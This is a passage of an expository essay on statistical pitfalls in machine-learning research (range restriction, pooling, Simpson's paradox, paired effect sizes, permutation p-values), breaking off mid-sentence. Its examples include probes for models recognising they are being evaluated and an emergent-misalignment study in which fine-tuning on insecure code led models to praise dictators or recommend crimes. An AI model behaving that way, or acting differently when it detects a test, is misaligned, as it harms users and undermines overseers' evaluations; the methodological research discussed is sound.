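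The most obvious correction, subtracting each question's average score and average length, would not reveal the problem. It would remove the differences between questions but leave the differences between styles, so the correlation would probably still be strongly negative.

### Does the correlation really reverse?

The author's claim that the pooled correlation reverses within styles is too strong. Only the step-by-step style has a positive correlation, and its confidence interval includes zero. That correlation is based on 40 responses, because the labelling rule could not classify the other 20. Responses in this style also reached the output length limit, and the author acknowledges that they provide labels but no usable measure of length.

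Among direct answers, the score's correlation with length is still −0.679. The label could explain this, since direct refusals tend to be longer than direct choices. The score's correlation with the label in this style is 0.780, so if the label's correlation with length were about −0.87, the label could account for the whole correlation between score and length (0.780 × −0.87 ≈ −0.68). The audit does not report the correlation between label and length for these 60 responses.

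The author's case against the length hypothesis rests mainly on the terse style, where the correlation is −0.025. But terse responses averaged 10.1 tokens with a standard deviation of only 5.6, and a narrow range weakens any correlation. Universities have the same difficulty when they check whether an entrance exam predicts success, because they see results only for applicants who did well enough to get in. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give a standard formula for estimating the full-range correlation from the restricted one. Rearranged to predict the restricted correlation, it is

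r = u·ρ / √(1 − ρ² + u²·ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation over the full range and u is the standard deviation in the narrow range divided by that in the full range. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with the same amount of scatter everywhere.

The average lengths imply a standard deviation of at least 120 tokens across all 220 responses, so u is less than 0.05. A full-range correlation of −0.66 to −0.76 would then shrink to between about −0.03 and −0.05 among terse responses. The observed value of −0.025 is close to what the length hypothesis predicts, so on this assumption it is not evidence against the hypothesis.

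The result changes if the relationship is not linear. Suppose each doubling of length has the same effect on the score. Terse responses would then cover a larger part of the range, since 5 and 20 tokens are two doublings apart. The expected correlation would be roughly −0.35, which is outside the confidence interval for the terse style and would be evidence against the hypothesis.

*HalluCXR* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination in AI interpretations of chest X-rays, has a similar ambiguity. Response length identified hallucinated answers with an AUROC of 0.782 overall, but 0.449 on targeted questions, where the answers were all short. The paper attributes the lower AUROC to the narrow range of lengths, but length may instead be unrelated to hallucination on those questions.

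The terse responses in the bias-head audit are good evidence against the range problem. They barely differed in length, yet their scores still varied and correlated with the fairness label at 0.725 (the audit's text gives 0.690, perhaps as a rank correlation). This could not have happened if the score depended only on length. The evidence is not overwhelming, because only 13 of the 60 terse responses were fair, but a 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.58 to 0.83.

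So the heads do not simply track length, but length may still affect their scores. A researcher could test this with prompts that are identical except that they request answers of 10, 40 or 160 words.

### What changing the prompts revealed

Before running the experiment, the author expected the score to follow length and wrote down four predictions. The score's correlation with length would be above 0.5 in absolute value and would remain after controlling for the label. Its correlation with the label would be near zero and would disappear after controlling for length. The predictions about length held, but those about the label failed.

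The successful predictions were weak tests. The pooled correlation of −0.758 satisfies the first prediction, but most of it comes from differences between styles. The predictions about the label were more informative because the new prompts made the link between label and length much weaker. In the original data, a head that followed length would have had nearly the same scores as one that followed the label. The 47 terse responses that chose a group and the 13 that declined to choose were all short, so a head that followed the label would score the two sets differently, while one that followed length would score them similarly.

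More statistical controls on the original responses could not have provided this information, because controlling for length means comparing fair and unfair responses of the same length, and the original data had few such pairs.

The new prompts were also a fairer test of the heads. The author had chosen the ten heads because they scored highly on unfair responses in the direct and step-by-step styles, so positive correlations with the label in those styles were partly guaranteed. The terse and verbose responses were not used to choose the heads, although they answered the same questions.

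### Fairness or the name of a group

A correlation with the fairness label still does not show that the heads encode fairness, because among the terse responses the label almost matched whether the response named a social group (correlation 0.951). Under the audit's labelling rule, a response can be unfair only if it names a group. All 47 unfair responses therefore named one, and 12 of the 13 fair responses did not. A typical short refusal said that the trait does not depend on gender, without mentioning men or women.

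Length alone explained 1.0% of the variance in the terse scores. Length and group names explained 53.4%, length and the label 55.0%, and all three 55.8%. The label's slight advantage over group names comes from the one response out of 60 on which they differ, so the terse data have a sample size of one for deciding between fairness and group names. The other 59 responses show that the score is related to at least one of the two.

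The paper's abstract extends this to any fixed prompt, but the author measured it only in the terse style. A ten-token refusal has little room to name both groups, whereas a longer one might say that neither men nor women are more trustworthy. If the 13 verbose refusals and 31 step-by-step refusals often name groups, the existing data could help separate the two explanations. Otherwise, a prompt could ask the model to mention both groups whether or not it chooses one. The author suggests comparing the probabilities the model gives to a fixed set of answers instead of analysing what it writes.

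### Crossing prompt styles in studies of evaluation awareness

Separating two properties that normally occur together has also changed the interpretation of probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Researchers usually train these probes to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user requests, but benchmark questions also have a recognisable format, such as four labelled options. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on 1,076 prompts of each kind, matched for length, and then rewrote user requests in a benchmark format. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as evaluations, but none of a set of conversational test prompts.

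A second probe, trained on all four combinations of format and context, made the first mistake on only 7.2% of rewritten requests and recognised every conversational test prompt. This might mean the model does represent evaluation separately from format, but the probe could also have learned to tell datasets apart, because all the conversational test prompts came from one dataset of dialogues and the conversational user requests from another.

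Small changes of wording can even reverse a correlation. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six ways to present a task as an evaluation and six ways to present it as ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs around identical task text. For each pair, Noël measured how well the difference in activations between the two wordings separated 400 other prompts into tests and real requests. Across four Qwen2.5 models, this measure correlated with the logarithm of model size at +0.94 for one pair, −0.02 for another and −0.82 for a third. These three pairs differed only in the wording for ordinary use. Of the 36 correlations, 21 were positive and 15 negative.

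With four models, even the correlation of +0.94 has a p-value of 0.06. But random variation among the 400 test prompts does not explain the reversals. When Noël split those prompts in half, each pair of wordings gave a similar trend in both halves, with a reliability of 0.874. Larger test sets would therefore make each trend more precise, but the 36 trends would still disagree.

Noël also estimated how reliably the measure could rank the models, on a scale from 0 to 1. With one pair of wordings and one sample of test prompts, the reliability was 0.018. An unlimited number of test prompts would raise it only to 0.021, while an unlimited number of wordings would raise it to 0.541.

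## Pooling over languages, datasets and model configurations

Mixing four prompt styles made the bias heads' correlation with length look stronger than it was in any single style. Pooling can also hide a correlation, reverse its sign or leave it unchanged. Researchers who combine languages, datasets or model configurations usually can't tell which has happened until they calculate the correlation for the pooled data and for each group separately.

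### Choosing the wrong statistic

In *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, Ogunade (2026) looked for a way to tell, with little computation, which inputs are worth sending to a larger model. The test data were 600 sentence pairs in each of 15 African languages, and the task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair, Ogunade measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose when a larger model replaced a small one, then correlated this gain with statistics computed from a multilingual model's activations.

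Angular dispersion measures how much the activation vectors of a text's tokens differ in direction. With T tokens, and each token's vector scaled to a length of 1 and written uₜ,

angular dispersion = 1 − ‖(1/T) Σ uₜ‖

This is 0 if all the vectors point the same way and 1 if they cancel out completely.

Effective rank measures how many dimensions the vectors occupy. If pᵢ is the share of their variance along the i-th principal direction,

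effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

The effective rank is 10 if ten directions share the variance equally, and close to 1 if one direction has nearly all of it.

| Statistic | Correlated with | Variance between languages | Pooled | Within languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angular dispersion | gain in probability | 76% | +0.296 | +0.061 |
| Effective rank | gain in probability | 4% | −0.009 | −0.127 |
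| Effective rank | change in correctness | 4% | +0.050 | −0.027 |

These are rank correlations that control for the small model's confidence, the number of tokens and how finely the tokenizer split the words. The last column combines 15 estimates, one per language.

Angular dispersion depends mostly on the language, and languages also differ in how much they gain from the larger model. The pooled correlation of +0.296 therefore mainly reflects differences between languages. Screening Ogunade's 27 candidate features by pooled correlation would keep angular dispersion and discard effective rank. But effective rank would be more useful to a system choosing between two inputs in the same language, because its correlation with the gain within a language is about twice as strong.

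In the bottom row, the outcome is whether the larger model turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. The pooled correlation is positive, while the within-language correlation is negative but not significant after correction for 27 features (p = 0.28). If the 9,000 examples were independent, the pooled correlation would have a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁶. Pooling therefore made the evidence for a positive correlation appear strong, although the better estimate is near zero.

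The correlation of −0.127 is probably real. Its published p-value of 5.8 × 10⁻³² is too small, because the benchmark translates the same 600 sentence pairs into every language. But with only 600 independent observations, the p-value would still be about 0.002, and the correlation was negative in 12 of the 15 languages. The correlation is also small. In the 11 languages where Ogunade tested routing, the best method reached 54.5% accuracy when it sent 60% of inputs to the larger model. Sending every input to the larger model gave 57.7%, and perfect routing would have given 68.8%.

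About 13% of the variance in the probability gain lies between languages, which is too little to fully explain these results. By the decomposition formula, differences between languages could have moved the pooled correlation for effective rank no closer to zero than about −0.05, but it was −0.009. The controls are a likely reason for the difference. Longer texts tend to have a higher effective rank, so adjusting for the number of tokens removes much of the variation in effective rank within languages, and differences between languages make up a larger share of what remains.

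Ogunade also tested whether this share predicts how much pooling distorts a correlation. Across the 27 features the relationship was +0.415, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.74. Nearly all of it came from one of the three models that supplied the features (+0.917, compared with +0.133 for each of the others), so he dropped the claim.

### Three hundred synthetic configurations

In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) looked for statistics that predict how well steering will work. Steering means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The vector is often the average difference between activations for wanted and unwanted answers. Steering works much better for some behaviours than for others.

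The best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the variance among activations of the same kind. Across six models and 38 datasets, its correlation with steerability was 0.76. Controlling for either the dataset or the layer lowered this only to 0.74.

To find out why, they generated artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of the behaviour. They used 300 configurations, which differed in the number of dimensions, the number of background features and how much those features overlapped. They ran each configuration 20 times, using four random seeds for each of five sizes of gap between wanted and unwanted examples. They then correlated each statistic with how closely the steering vector matched the true direction.

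| Statistic | Pooled (6,000 runs) | Median within configurations | Middle half of configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | +0.91 | +0.92 | 0.89 to 0.96 |
| Alignment of individual differences with the vector | +0.90 | +0.92 | 0.89 to 0.96 |
| Manifold capacity (how easily the two groups separate) | +0.43 | +0.22 | 0.08 to 0.38 |
| Intrinsic dimension (how many dimensions the differences need) | −0.42 | +0.006 | −0.15 to 0.16 |

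The pooled correlation for intrinsic dimension has a 95% interval of −0.44 to −0.41, yet within a typical configuration there is no correlation. If the true correlation were zero in every configuration, chance alone would put the middle half of estimates from 20 runs between about −0.15 and 0.15, almost exactly the observed range. There is therefore little reason to think that positive correlations in some configurations are cancelling negative ones in others, although this is possible in principle.

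The correlations for signal-to-noise ratio and alignment remained without pooling, so pooling did not create them. But they are less impressive than they look, because the main thing that varies within a configuration is the gap between wanted and unwanted examples. A wider gap both raises the signal-to-noise ratio and makes the true direction easier to recover.

Intrinsic dimension was also unreliable in the real models. In all six, its correlation with steerability was positive overall (0.16 to 0.39) but negative among the 26 datasets that test for personality traits and similar dispositions (−0.07 to −0.29). The positive overall correlation came from the 12 safety and truthfulness datasets and from differences between the groups of datasets.

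### Simpson's paradox

In the extreme case, known as Simpson's paradox, a relationship holds in every group but reverses when the groups are combined. The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026) gives overall admission rates of 44.5% for men and 30.4% for women. Women had the higher rate in four of the six departments behind these figures, but they had applied more often than men to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

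*Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) lists some milder variants of Simpson's paradox. In Yule's association paradox, two variables are unassociated within each group but associated in the combined data, as with intrinsic dimension in the synthetic data. In the amalgamation paradox, the association in the combined data is stronger or weaker than in every group.

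A reversal needs surprisingly little variation between regimes if the correlation within them is weak. Suppose a share h of the variance in both quantities lies between regimes, and the two correlations have opposite signs. By the decomposition formula, the pooled correlation takes the sign of r_between whenever

h · |r_between| > (1 − h) · |r_within|

With r_within = −0.1 and r_between = 0.9, this happens when h exceeds 10%. Many correlations in interpretability research are about as weak as this r_within.

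*Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a reversal of this kind. The paper proposed that a model struggles to combine two concepts when it represents them in similar directions, because the representations interfere. One test used two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. Within groups of similar questions, more interference went with lower accuracy, as predicted. But across all the questions, the correlation between interference and correctness was +0.178, because the groups differed in both difficulty and typical interference. Subtracting each group's average activation before measuring interference changed the correlation to −0.210.

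A second test covered factual questions in ten languages, with 20 topics per language. The correlation between a topic's interference and the model's accuracy averaged −0.32 across languages. It was negative in nine of them, reaching −0.68 in Ukrainian, and slightly positive (+0.11) in Vietnamese. When Lu and colleagues pooled all 200 combinations of language and topic, they found only a weak negative correlation.

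This can happen without an opposing trend between languages. The model failed on 22% of the individual facts in Dutch and 71% in Korean, and a topic's interference may not explain such differences in accuracy. If half the variance in both interference and accuracy lay between languages, and the languages' averages were unrelated, a within-language correlation of −0.32 would become −0.16 after pooling. The ten languages' correlations are not independent confirmations, because the topics are the same in every language. The correlation across individual facts is better support, since it was negative in all ten languages (−0.08 to −0.29).

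Pooling can hide effects that matter for safety. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a model to be less biased about one attribute makes it more biased about others. It found no sign of this when it pooled all contexts, but in ambiguous contexts alone, bias became significantly worse for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

### Hallucination and response length

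Sometimes a correlation varies so much between datasets that no single value describes them all. Dahlem and colleagues report that the correlation between response length and hallucination is +0.70 on the benchmark HaluEval, −0.21 on MedHallu and −0.13 on TruthfulQA, although the last is not quite significant (p = 0.057).

A pooled correlation would depend on how many responses came from each benchmark. If the benchmarks had the same averages and the same spread, it would be 0.12 with equal numbers of responses and 0.57 with the full sets that Dahlem and colleagues list (10,000, 1,000 and 817), and neither figure would be accurate for any of the three benchmarks.

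The benchmarks supplied both the factual and the hallucinated responses, and the models only processed them. These correlations therefore reflect how the benchmarks' creators obtained the text, and they don't show that models write more when they make things up.

Length alone has an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval, so any internal feature that encodes length will look like an excellent hallucination detector there. For example, one detection method uses the attention weight from each token to itself. In a model where tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, equal attention would give the i-th token a weight of 1/i on itself. The average would then be about 0.29 for a text of ten tokens and 0.05 for a text of a hundred, regardless of its content.

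On MedHallu, the same detector would tend to rank responses backwards. Length has an AUROC of 0.74 there, presumably with shorter responses scored as more likely to be hallucinated, so a detector that learned the opposite rule from HaluEval would score about 0.26.

Dahlem and colleagues therefore compare responses of similar length. They sort the responses into bins by length, remove any remaining linear trend and calculate an AUROC in each bin. They average the AUROCs, giving more weight to bins with more pairs of one factual and one hallucinated response. Length itself scores about 0.5 on this measure.

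HaluEval allows few such comparisons. The share of hallucinated responses is a few percent in one quarter of the length range and about 99% in another. A quarter with a 99-to-1 split has only 4% as many pairs of hallucinated and non-hallucinated responses as an evenly split quarter, so the result depends mostly on responses of medium length.

The choice of regimes also affects how much a result appears to vary. In *HalluCXR*, the AUROC of length ranged only from 0.765 to 0.798 across four strata of the data, but it was 0.789 for clinical reasoning questions and 0.645 for open-ended ones.

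Splitting the data by length is a poor way to test whether length matters. On one dataset in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the hallucination rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of responses to 85% in the longest. Within each fifth, length predicted hallucination only slightly better than chance, with average AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.57. This may be because each fifth covers a narrow range of lengths, as with the terse responses in the bias-head audit.

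Pooling correct and incorrect answers can also inflate a correlation. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tested whether a model's confidence in the first token of its answer merely tracks the answer's length. On the PopQA dataset, the correlation for a Llama model was −0.16, but it shrank to −0.02 after controlling for correctness. Wrong answers were longer and the model was less confident in them, which explained nearly all of the correlation. On TriviaQA, a correlation of about −0.18 remained after the same control.

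### When the correlation between regimes is the right one

People who type quickly make fewer mistakes than slow typists, but each person makes more mistakes when typing faster than usual. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* uses this example, from the psychologist Ellen Hamaker, to argue that both correlations can be meaningful. An employer choosing between typists needs the correlation between people, while a typist deciding whether to slow down needs the correlation within a person. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) argues that the paradox is most likely when researchers use evidence about differences between people to draw conclusions about changes within a person, or the reverse.

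The African-language data could also serve two purposes. A developer needs the correlation within languages to decide which sentences to send to the larger model, and the correlation among the languages' averages to decide which languages to run on it. Angular dispersion might be useful for the second decision. The published figures imply a correlation of about 0.87 among the averages, although the controls make this a rough guess. The evidence for that decision would be 15 languages instead of 9,000 examples, and seven of the 15 are Bantu languages, which may behave alike.

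Treating languages as the independent unit can change a conclusion. Ogunade found that one model was 2.2 percentage points more accurate than another with twice as many parameters. Resampling individual examples gave a 95% interval of 0.9 to 3.5 points. Resampling languages, and then examples within them, widened the interval to −3.5 to 8.3 points, which includes zero.

For causal claims, a researcher also has to ask why the regimes differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* recommends using the back-door criterion to choose between combined and separate figures. Broadly, the researcher should control for common causes of the two quantities, but not for anything the suspected cause affects.

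Suppose a model's responses are harmful 50% of the time when it role-plays and 10% of the time otherwise, with or without a steering vector. Role-play makes up 20% of the unsteered responses and 80% of the steered ones. The overall rate of harmful responses is then 18% without steering and 42% with it, even though steering doesn't change the rate within either type of response.

If the prompts determined when the model role-played, and the researcher happened to steer mostly on role-play prompts, the 24-point gap is not evidence about the effect of steering, and the separate figures are the right ones to use. But if the prompts were the same with and without steering, and steering made the model role-play more often, then steering did cause the additional harm, and controlling for role-play would hide it. The numbers are identical in both cases, so the researcher has to know how the data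 were produced to choose between the pooled and separate figures.

At Berkeley, gender may have influenced which department applicants chose. The departmental figures are the right ones for judging whether each department treated men and women alike. The overall gap also includes the effect of whatever led women to apply to more selective departments, so it is more relevant to how many women the university admitted.

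Response length is harder to classify. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated responses tend to be longer and suggested that this may reflect how models generate incorrect information. If hallucinating makes a model write more, controlling for length discards real evidence, and a detector could legitimately use length, at least for responses that the model wrote itself. But counting words takes much less computation than analysing activations, so a researcher who claims that an internal feature adds information beyond length still needs the length-controlled score.

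## A tiny p-value for a small effect: the first training step towards misalignment

A small effect can have a tiny p-value even when the researcher counts the right units and keeps regimes separate. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* contains a clear example, an effect it describes as "consistent rather than large".

Emergent misalignment is a side effect of fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke et al., 2026) describes how models fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to code, sometimes praising dictators or recommending crimes. In the original experiments, the models gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a wider set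 of 48.

Models trained on secure code did not behave this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code with prompts that presented it as teaching material, as *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises. The apparent intent behind the code therefore seems to matter more than the code itself, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has broad effects.

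To see whether intent matters from the start, the persona study tested whether the first training step on insecure code pushes a model towards misaligned answers more than the first step on the educational version does.

### Measuring a single step

The author used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 75 prompts, almost none of them about code. Each prompt came with pairs of answers of similar length, written by fine-tuned models. A judge model had rated one answer in each pair as misaligned and the other as aligned. The margin for a pair is

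M = log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each answer. The unit is the nat, because the logarithms are natural ones. Before fine-tuning, the margin averaged −79 nats, so the model strongly preferred the aligned answers.

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its error on the training examples. The optimizer in this study, Adam, divides the gradient for each parameter by a running estimate of the gradient's size. At the first step there has been only one gradient, so the division leaves a plus or minus sign, and every parameter moves by the same amount. The author calculated how quickly the margin would change in that direction:

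R = Σ (∂M/∂θⱼ) · uⱼ, where uⱼ = −sign(∂L/∂θⱼ)

Here θⱼ is the j-th parameter and L is the average error on 64 training examples. A positive R means the step favours the misaligned answer. R is in nats per unit step, and a unit step would change each of roughly ten billion parameters by 1. Real steps are far smaller, so an R in the millions does not imply a large change in the model.

### Seventy-five prompts

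Most prompts had two or three pairs of answers, for a total of 195 rows. The author averaged the rows for each prompt and treated each of the 75 prompts as an independent cluster. Counting rows would have inflated the sample size by a factor of only 2.6. The study's later test of behaviour had 5,200 responses to eight questions, so counting responses there would have inflated the sample size by a factor of 650.

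Across the 75 clusters, R was higher for insecure code by an average of 1.297 million, with a 95% interval of 0.710 to 1.877 million. The difference was positive in 52 clusters (69%). A permutation test gave p = 10⁻⁴, the lowest value it could return.

Even 75 clusters may be too many to treat as independent. According to the paper, paraphrases of a question belong to one cluster, but its breakdown by category lists five clusters for each of six questions, probably the original wording and four paraphrases. Those 30 clusters account for 73% of the total difference. Their average difference is 2.37 million, compared with 0.58 million for the other 45. A stricter analysis could treat each of the 23 categories as one unit. A t-test on the published category averages gives a mean difference of 1.44 million and a p-value of about 0.005, so the effect is probably still there, but the evidence for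 it is weaker.

The author acknowledges that tests of methods for removing misalignment from a trained model break the one-prompt, one-unit rule by counting each of the 195 rows as a unit. One test checked whether an edit reduced misalignment more than it reduced the model's ability to portray a bad character on request. When analysed by row, the confidence interval was narrow enough to rule out a difference of more than 0.4 standard deviations. By prompt, it was too wide to do so, and the author therefore claims only to have found no difference. In another experiment, which restricted what fine-tuning could change, the p-value was 0.033 by row and 0.052 by prompt, although the estimated effect was larger by prompt.

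### Why the difference is consistent but small

R was roughly 17 million for both versions of the code, differing by about 7%. Prompts differed much more, with some shifting towards the misaligned answer after almost any training and others barely moving. R also predicted how far each prompt's margin would move during real fine-tuning, with a correlation of about 0.8, but mainly because the same prompts move whatever the training data is.

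These differences between prompts are almost identical for the two versions of the code, with a correlation of 0.988. The variance of a paired difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ), so subtracting one reading from the other for each prompt leaves a standard deviation only about 0.16 times that of the readings. The table shows how this affects Cohen's d (the average difference divided by a standard deviation) and a t-test. The last two rows are calculated from the published figures.

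| | Unpaired | Paired by prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | about 16 million | 2.58 million |
| Cohen's d | 0.080 | 0.502 |
| t | 0.49 | 4.35 |
| p | about 0.6 | about 4 × 10⁻⁵ |

Both columns use the same 150 readings and the same average difference. An unpaired comparison would need about 5,900 prompts for each version of the code to reach a t of 4.35.

The study's main effect size is Cliff's δ, which here is the chance that a random insecure reading is higher than a random educational one, minus the chance that it is lower. It ranges from −1 to 1 and depends only on the order of the values, so it can be interpreted even though the units of R are hard to interpret. Comparing each of the 75 insecure readings with each of the 75 educational readings makes 5,625 pairs. The reported δ of 0.075 means that the insecure reading was higher in about 54% of these pairs and lower in about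 46%.

Comparing only the two readings for the same prompt gives a much larger δ. The insecure reading was higher for 52 prompts and lower for 23, so the paired δ is (52 − 23)/75 = 0.39. According to its methods section, the paper uses the paired version for paired data, but 0.075 must be the unpaired δ, because the paired one can only be a multiple of 1/75. The paired value measures how consistently the framing matters for a given prompt, while the unpaired value reflects how little it matters compared with the choice of prompt.

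Cohen's d can also make a smaller difference look larger. R was 0.88 million higher for insecure code than for secure code, about two thirds of the difference between the insecure and educational versions. But the difference between insecure and secure code was positive in 84% of prompts and varied less between them, so its paired d was 0.887, compared with 0.502 for the difference between the insecure and educational versions.

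Harmless training data gives a better sense of scale. To compare directions, the author divided R by the lengths of the gradient and the step, which gives the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine was 0.0192 for insecure code, 0.0178 for the educational version and 0.0233 for ordinary helpful conversations. A first step on harmless chat therefore favoured misaligned answers more than a first step on insecure code did. This gap is nearly three times the effect of the framing, but its p-value of 0.013 is over a hundred times that of the framing effect, because the gap varies much more from prompt to prompt.

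The evidence supports only the claim that the framing of this particular code changes the direction of the first training step. R cannot identify harmful training data on its own.

### The smallest p-value that 10,000 shuffles can give

If the framing made no difference, each of the 75 paired differences would be as likely to be negative as positive. The study's permutation test flips their signs at random, recalculates the average and repeats this 10,000 times. Then

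p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as extreme as the real result) / (10,000 + 1)

The added 1s count the real data as one of the possible arrangements. Without them, the test could return a p-value of zero, which a finite number of shuffles can't justify. If no shuffle is as extreme as the real result, p is 1/10,001, or just under 10⁻⁴. An effect twice as large would give the same p-value, so 10⁻⁴ means only that the true p-value is probably very small.

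The t-test's p-value of 4 × 10⁻⁵ suggests that fewer than one shuffle in 10,000 would be as extreme as the real data. A million shuffles would estimate the p-value properly and take little computing time, but readers would learn nothing more about the size of the effect.

The number of possible arrangements can also limit a permutation test, as it did with the nine fine-tuning runs in the persistent-homology study. That isn't a problem for 75 signs, which have about 4 × 10²² arrangements, but another test in the paper has only 70. It compares the directions associated with a reckless persona with those associated with writing style or topic, by dividing eight sets of directions into two groups of four. Swapping the two groups leaves the statistic unchanged, so at least two of the 70 arrangements always tie and the exact p-value cannot be below 0.029. The published values, 0.015 for style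 and 0.009 for topic, are both below this minimum.

### What eight questions can show about behaviour

The author also fine-tuned the model on each version of the code, with three runs per version. At two points in each run, the author collected 400 responses, 50 to each of the eight questions from the original research, and a judge model rated them. The model had given no misaligned responses before fine-tuning. Afterwards, 1.8% to 5.2% of responses were misaligned in the insecure code runs and 4.5% to 8.0% in the educational runs. At both points, all three educational runs had higher rates than all three insecure runs, the reverse of the original finding.

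The 400 responses make these rates look more precise than they are. The highest rate for insecure code was 21 of 400 responses. Treating the responses as independent gives a 95% interval of about 3% to 8%, but the study's interval, which resamples questions, runs from 0% to 15%. One question accounted for much of the misalignment in every run. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that misalignment was broad but uneven across questions.

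Three of the eight questions never produced a misaligned response in any run, so only five could reveal a difference between the two versions of the code. Five differences have 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. If the question is the independent unit, no result on these questions could have been significant at the 5% level, however many responses the author collected.

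The missing order therefore does not show that framing has no effect on behaviour, and the reversed order is weak evidence that educational framing makes models worse. The results do show that this model became less misaligned than the original ones. The original rate of 20% is above the interval for every insecure run, although the two studies used different judge models.

The margin still showed the expected order at the end of training, having risen by an average of 39.5 nats for insecure code and 35.0 nats for the educational version. This matched the first step, but the judged responses did not. They may differ because the model still preferred the aligned answers by about 40 nats on average, so the extra 4.5 nats from insecure code might rarely change what it writes.

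The judge was also imprecise. It scored alignment from 0 to 100, and a response counted as misaligned if it was reasonably coherent and scored below 30. In another of the study's experiments, more than 80% of the scores were either 20 or 30. A small change in how the judge used those two scores could have changed the misalignment rate considerably.

### When a large effect answers another question

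A large effect can still be irrelevant to a study's main claim. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) tested transformers trained on gene activity in millions of individual cells. Some researchers take high attention between two genes in these models as a sign that one gene regulates the other.

The smallest p-value in the evaluation comes from comparing gene correlations across species. Kendiukhov measured how strongly the activity of regulator genes correlated with that of their possible targets, separately in human and mouse lung cells. Across 25,876 gene pairs, the human and mouse values had a rank correlation of 0.743 (p < 10⁻³⁰⁰). The pairs are not independent, since many share a regulator, and the evaluation lists only 61 regulators. But even 61 independent observations would give a p-value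 of about 10⁻¹¹, so the relationship is both real and strong. It shows that genes whose activity rises and falls together in humans tend to do so in mice, but because the test did not involve attention, it is not evidence that attention reveals regulation.

To test attention, Kendiukhov used experiments that suppressed one gene at a time and recorded which other genes changed their activity. The measure was AUROC, here the probability that a predictor ranks a gene that changed above one that did not, with ties counting as half. It is Cliff's δ on a different scale:

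AUROC = (1 + δ) / 2

The first-step δ of 0.075 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.538. The table gives the results for two types of human cell. The three simple statistics are a gene's average activity, its variance and the share of cells in which it was not detected.

| Predictor | K562 (leukaemia cells) | RPE1 (retinal cells) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention between the two genes | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation between the two genes | 0.703 | 0.658 |
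| Variance of the target gene | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Three simple statistics combined | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change from adding attention to these three | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

In the retinal cells, attention outperformed correlation by about 0.09, with p = 2.2 × 10⁻⁵⁴ across 1,167 suppressed genes. But a gene's variance, which can be calculated without a model, predicted the changes better than attention did, so the tiny p-value isn't strong evidence that attention captures regulation. A gene whose activity varies widely is likely to change whichever other gene the experimenters suppress. Attention can therefore predict changes by reflecting this variability, without any information about which gene regulates which.

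Adding attention to the three simple statistics raised the AUROC by only 0.0001. The 95% interval for this gain, based on 3.8 million gene pairs, excludes zero, but the gain is far too small to be useful.

Kendiukhov argues that too little data cannot explain why the leukaemia cells showed no gain, because 559,720 gene pairs give over 99% power to detect an increase of 0.005. That calculation treats the pairs as independent, but they come from only 280 suppressed genes. The confidence interval is better evidence because it comes from resampling those genes. It runs from −0.001 to 0.000, which excludes a gain of 0.005.

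The advantage of 0.09 matters to a researcher choosing either attention or correlation as the only predictor. Judging whether attention contains information about regulation requires knowing its gain over simpler predictors. Even a gain of zero is not conclusive, because Kendiukhov had no positive control, meaning a case with known regulatory links to confirm that the method can detect them.

### How averaging changes an effect size

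Averaging data can increase an effect size. Paul Bogdan illustrates this with an imaginary study of school lunches. Researchers randomly assign 40 schools, each with 100 students, to serve normal lunches or lunches with 100 or 200 extra calories. The correlation between extra calories and exam scores might be 0.05 across the 4,000 students but 0.20 across the 40 school averages, because averaging removes most of the variation among students that is unrelated to lunch.

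The formula for splitting a pooled correlation shows how the two figures fit together. All students at a school get the same lunch, so all the variance in calories lies between schools. The correlation across students is then

r(students) = η · r(schools)

where η² is the share of the variance in exam scores that lies between the school averages. Bogdan's figures imply that η is 0.25, so about 6% of the variance lies between schools.

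The correlation is larger across the 40 schools than across the 4,000 students, but the evidence for it is weaker. The standard test gives p = 0.2 for the schools and p = 0.002 for the students. The school-level p-value is the right one, because the researchers assigned lunches to schools, not to individual students.

Bogdan points out that the correlation would also rise if the exam had more questions, which would make it more reliable, or if the lunches differed more, for example by 150 and 300 calories. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that does not come from measurement error. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 would increase the correlation across students from 0.05 to

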